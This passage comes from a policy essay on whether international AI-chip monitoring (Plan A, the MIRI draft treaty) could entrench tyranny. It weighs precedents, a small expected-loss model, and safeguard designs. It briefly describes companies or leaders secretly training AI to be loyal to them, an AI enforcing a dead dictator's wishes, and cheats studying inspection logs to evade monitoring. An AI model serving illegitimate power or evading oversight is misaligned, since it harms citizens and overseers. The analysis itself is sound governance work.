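Other powers have lasted much longer. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every later president has renewed it. Egypt's government kept extending the state of emergency that followed Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981. It ended in 2012, the year after a revolution overthrew Hosni Mubarak. Many Egyptians had wanted to end it long before, but Mubarak's party controlled the parliament that voted on the extensions.

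Britain's population registers may be the closest precedent for a chip registry. The government introduced identity cards in 1939 for wartime purposes such as rationing and conscription, and kept them until 1952, by which time dozens of agencies were using the records. Parliament approved a new register in 2006. A new government abolished it after the 2010 election, and officials shredded the hard drives.

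International inspections have often ended, sometimes on schedule. In 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors each began a permanent watch outside one of the other country's missile plants. They left in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2020. The UN Security Council closed its inspection commission for Iraq in 2007. International inspectorates may be easier to end than domestic surveillance because some powerful government usually resents them. Weak states have less freedom to end inspections. Iraq, for example, couldn't dismiss its inspectors without risking an attack.

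The AI Diffusion Rule is the most relevant recent case. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to control chip exports to most of the world. That May, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally repeal it until November 2026. In the same month, officials introduced the new rule on remote access to chips, which is stricter in some respects. An individual rule was therefore fairly easy to reverse, but American control over chips abroad remained.

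Most of these examples come from countries where the opposition could still win elections, sue the government or publish leaked documents. They are good evidence that a healthy democracy could cancel a chip registry, but much weaker evidence that a country could cancel one that had given its government new ways to stop opponents from doing any of those things.

### How monitoring could become permanent

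The economist Bryan Caplan contributed a chapter on totalitarianism to a 2008 book about global catastrophes. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, but he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating a world government.

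Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader. Potential successors who learn about life in freer countries may lose faith in the system (Econlib 2005). A regime that cut them off from the outside world would fall dangerously far behind its rivals, but a world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan therefore sees danger both in any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and in movement towards world government.

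Advanced AI could be such a technology, because an AI system that enforced a dead dictator's wishes would never age or lose faith. Caplan's theory is therefore a reason to worry about both a worldwide monitoring authority and a race that might put such an AI system in a dictator's hands.

Bostrom accepts that better tools for social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured such a government, it might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

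Control over AI chips would be unusually powerful because strict rules require strong enforcement and much of the economy may come to depend on the chips. A government that could cut off computing power could ruin an opposition party or a newspaper without arresting anyone. Some critics think this power is especially dangerous while many democracies are becoming less democratic, because leaders who are already weakening courts and elections would be likely to misuse it. They add that a permanent tyranny could cause so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

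Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A would create a world government. The United States and China would remain rivals with separate armies, and Americans could still vote. For a chip regime to become a permanent tyranny, someone would have to seize control of it, use it to dominate much of the world, and keep power for generations. *Stable totalitarianism* ranks this risk somewhat below the most urgent problems because it would require several unlikely steps.

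Lock-in could also preserve an existing dictatorship. If a treaty guaranteed the Chinese Communist Party advanced AI for policing its own people and a large share of whatever humanity builds later, the party could keep its power without conquering anyone. This is a good reason to negotiate over how governments use AI, as well as how many chips they have. It isn't a clear reason to reject monitoring, because China might build the same systems without a treaty.

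### Would a race concentrate power more?

Supporters of monitoring reply that the alternative could also end in dictatorship. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, describes how this could happen in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Only a few companies would survive a secret race, each with an enormous number of superintelligent AI systems. These companies, or their country's government, could destroy their competitors, and would have a pressing reason to do so before the competitors caught up. Their leaders could also secretly train the AI systems to be loyal to them. Alexander thinks the winning company might gradually merge with the most ambitious parts of its government.

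Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison. They accept that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarianism, but think the present course creates more.

Plan A's remedy is to spread AI among many companies and countries and to publish how they train it. When the interviewer asked whether this would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said he didn't think it was enough. He would add honest AI advisers for voters, limits on extremely persuasive AI systems, and a dividend to give citizens some economic power after they lose their jobs.

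Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A underestimates the danger from governments. He argues that states have enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has, and that the plan's verification system would detect governments that broke the agreement but wouldn't prevent them from abusing it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the American government can already see inside data centres. The president can also take control of a company through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, or block a model's release with export controls. The plan would let the public and foreign governments see what only the American government can see now.

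This reply makes the existing powers sound easier to use than they are. As one commenter pointed out, a president who uses them loses political support, and a court might stop him. A permanent tap on a data centre's network would avoid that confrontation. One of Plan A's authors accepted that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly, but added that the plan uses markets where it can, for example by letting companies trade permits.

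The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he accepts that it is well intended. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a race in which nothing goes seriously wrong. It also points out that free countries imposed much harsher restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic without becoming dictatorships. Those restrictions mostly ended, which supports premise 3. But there was strong pressure to lift lockdowns because they disrupted almost everyone's life. There would probably be less pressure to remove a network tap, since few voters would notice it.

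Alexander defends chip rules as a use of ordinary state powers, like those that govern controlled medicines. He lists several checks on chip buyers that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026, and admits that he hadn't heard of them. He takes the lack of protest as a sign that such rules are harmless, but it also shows how easily they can grow without anyone noticing.

Alexander recognises that enforcing a rule can do more harm than the rule itself. The ban on cocaine, for example, led to no-knock police raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. He expects fewer side effects from chip rules because there are few chip factories, and large companies own them. His argument is convincing for a registry of large clusters, but less so if better algorithms force inspectors to look for smaller and smaller ones.

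The danger of a race depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. If superintelligence is only a few years away and would give its owner overwhelming power, a race could easily produce a dictator. If progress is slower and many companies keep up with the leader, a race needn't have a single winner, and monitoring would add a risk of tyranny without removing a similar one.

### Adding tyranny to the ten-period model

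In the ten-period model, monitoring first has an expected loss of 1.9, compared with 3.63 for waiting one period and then monitoring only if the danger is real. Neither figure includes the risk of tyranny. Let *s* be the chance that monitoring, once begun, turns into a permanent tyranny, and suppose that the tyranny causes a loss of 100, the same as the catastrophe.

A government that monitors first always takes this risk. A government that waits takes it only if the danger is real (a 10 per cent chance) and no catastrophe happens in the first period (70 per cent), so in 7 per cent of cases. The expected losses become:

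monitor first = 1.9 + 100*s*

wait = 3.63 + 7*s*

Monitoring first is better only if 93*s* is less than 1.73, so the recommendation reverses if *s*, the chance of permanent tyranny, is above about 1.9 per cent.

Larger losses raise the limit only slightly. If the catastrophe and the tyranny each cause a loss of 1,000, the limit rises to 3.1 per cent, and it never exceeds about 3.2 per cent however large the losses become. In the original model, a large enough catastrophe could justify monitoring at almost any probability, but this no longer holds once monitoring can cause an equally large loss.

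Waiting may also lead to tyranny, if somebody wins the race and takes power. Let *t* be the chance of this, and suppose that monitoring from the start would prevent it. Waiting then costs another 100*t*, and monitoring can carry a higher risk and still be the better choice:

| Chance that waiting leads to tyranny (*t*) | Monitoring first is better if *s* is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
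| 2% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 12.6% |

The risk of tyranny under monitoring has to be judged against the risk under a race, and it can be two or three percentage points higher. If monitoring prevented only half the tyrannies that a race would produce, the limit in the 5 per cent row would fall to 4.5 per cent.

The length of the regime matters too. If the risk of tyranny builds up with each period of monitoring, and waiting carries no such risk, the limit is about 1.4 per cent per period, or roughly 13 per cent over all ten. A regime that stopped after one period because the danger wasn't real would avoid most of that risk.

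Nobody knows the value of *s*. Caplan's 5 per cent covers a thousand years and every possible cause. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours, but that figure isn't specific to tyranny. If a permanent tyranny takes three steps, each with a one in four chance, *s* is about 1.6 per cent, just under the original limit. If each step has a one in three chance, *s* is 3.7 per cent, nearly twice the limit. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell one in four from one in three.

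But some regimes are riskier than others. A list of chip owners would help a dictator far less than the power to inspect computations and switch off chips, so a government could reasonably believe that *s* is below the limit for a registry but above it for the full regime.

### Designs that make monitoring easier to end

A well-designed regime would have a lower *s*, but most proposed safeguards also make the regime easier to abandon while the danger remains.

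If a power has an expiry date, its supporters have to defend it again to renew it. But if a whole treaty lapsed every five years, either the United States or China could threaten to block its renewal unless it got concessions, and people running a secret project could prepare for the day the inspectors left. One compromise is to have the most oppressive powers, such as restrictions on publishing, expire soon and let the registry last longer.

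Renewal votes have a similar weakness. If monitoring prevents a catastrophe, voters may conclude that they never needed it. A vote also protects people only if those voting are independent of whoever holds the power. The American emergency over Iran came up for regular renewal, but the president renewed it himself. Egypt's state of emergency did too, and Mubarak's party approved it. Requiring a two-thirds majority in an elected legislature would be a much better check, though it would let a minority end the monitoring at a dangerous moment.

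Sharing control of the off switch makes it harder to misuse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who points out that some kinds of "pause button" concentrate power far more than others. A button that stops everyone's chips, including those of whoever presses it, is much less useful to a tyrant than one that stops only selected people's chips. Plan A is closer to the first kind, because a country that shut down its rival's chips would expect to lose its own.

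Even a shutdown that applies to everyone could hurt one side more. In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic suggested that China might trigger a shutdown if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and that an unstable American president might trigger one for no good reason. Requiring both governments to agree would prevent this, but it would also let either of them block a shutdown to protect a dangerous project of its own. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before a surveillance system can operate. Each additional party makes abuse harder but also slows the response to a real emergency.

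Public logs would help with the problem that Section 215 exposed. If the monitoring authority had to publish every inspection, shutdown and request for data, voters would know what they were renewing. A cheat could study the log to learn which sites inspectors rarely visited, but publishing each entry a few months late would reduce this risk. Courts or legislators would still have to act on what the log revealed.

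Limits on data are probably the easiest safeguard to drop. According to the same critic, Plan A's promise not to retain users' data fully covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. The critic also noted that Plan A has elaborate ways to stop the two governments from cheating each other, but nothing comparable to make them respect users' privacy.

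A commenter went further and argued that every plan for controlling AI has a near-identical version in which the people who carry it out also keep the power, and that they will always prefer that version. One of Plan A's authors replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are far better than one dictator. The author added that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that every alternative faces the same problem.

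The commenter's argument is too strong, since constitutions have sometimes restrained the people who wrote them, but it helps identify which safeguards are likely to last. The United States and China would each insist on inspecting the other's training runs, because each would be in danger if the other cheated. Neither would lose anything if both secretly read their own citizens' messages. Safeguards that protect ordinary people from both governments therefore need another means of enforcement, such as independent courts or technology that prevents inspectors from seeing private data. However, keeping more computing private also makes it easier to hide a dangerous project.

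A right of withdrawal protects states more than their citizens, and both plans penalise states that use it. Under the MIRI draft, a country that left would have to surrender or disable its large clusters. Under Plan A, each side would destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement. Kokotajlo suggests putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. He describes this as making progress reversible, but it would reverse only the growth of AI and leave governments with the power they had gained. Free withdrawal would be safer for liberty but much more dangerous if a country wanted to race. A treaty could let members leave the research rules and workload checks with a year's notice but require them to stay in the registry, so that other countries would at least see a race coming.

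Governments could also agree in advance on when to tighten or relax the rules. Buterin proposes triggers for a slowdown, such as a very severe pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent. A treaty could set triggers for ending restrictions too, such as several years without a serious failure in agreed safety tests. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expresses doubt that governments would keep such promises, because people have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI.

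There is a case for writing these safeguards early. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because it could take the place of a harsher one a government would otherwise build during a crisis. Higgs's history gives this some support, since governments gained many of their lasting powers in emergencies. But a system built early will exist even if the emergency never comes, and a future government could use it for something else.
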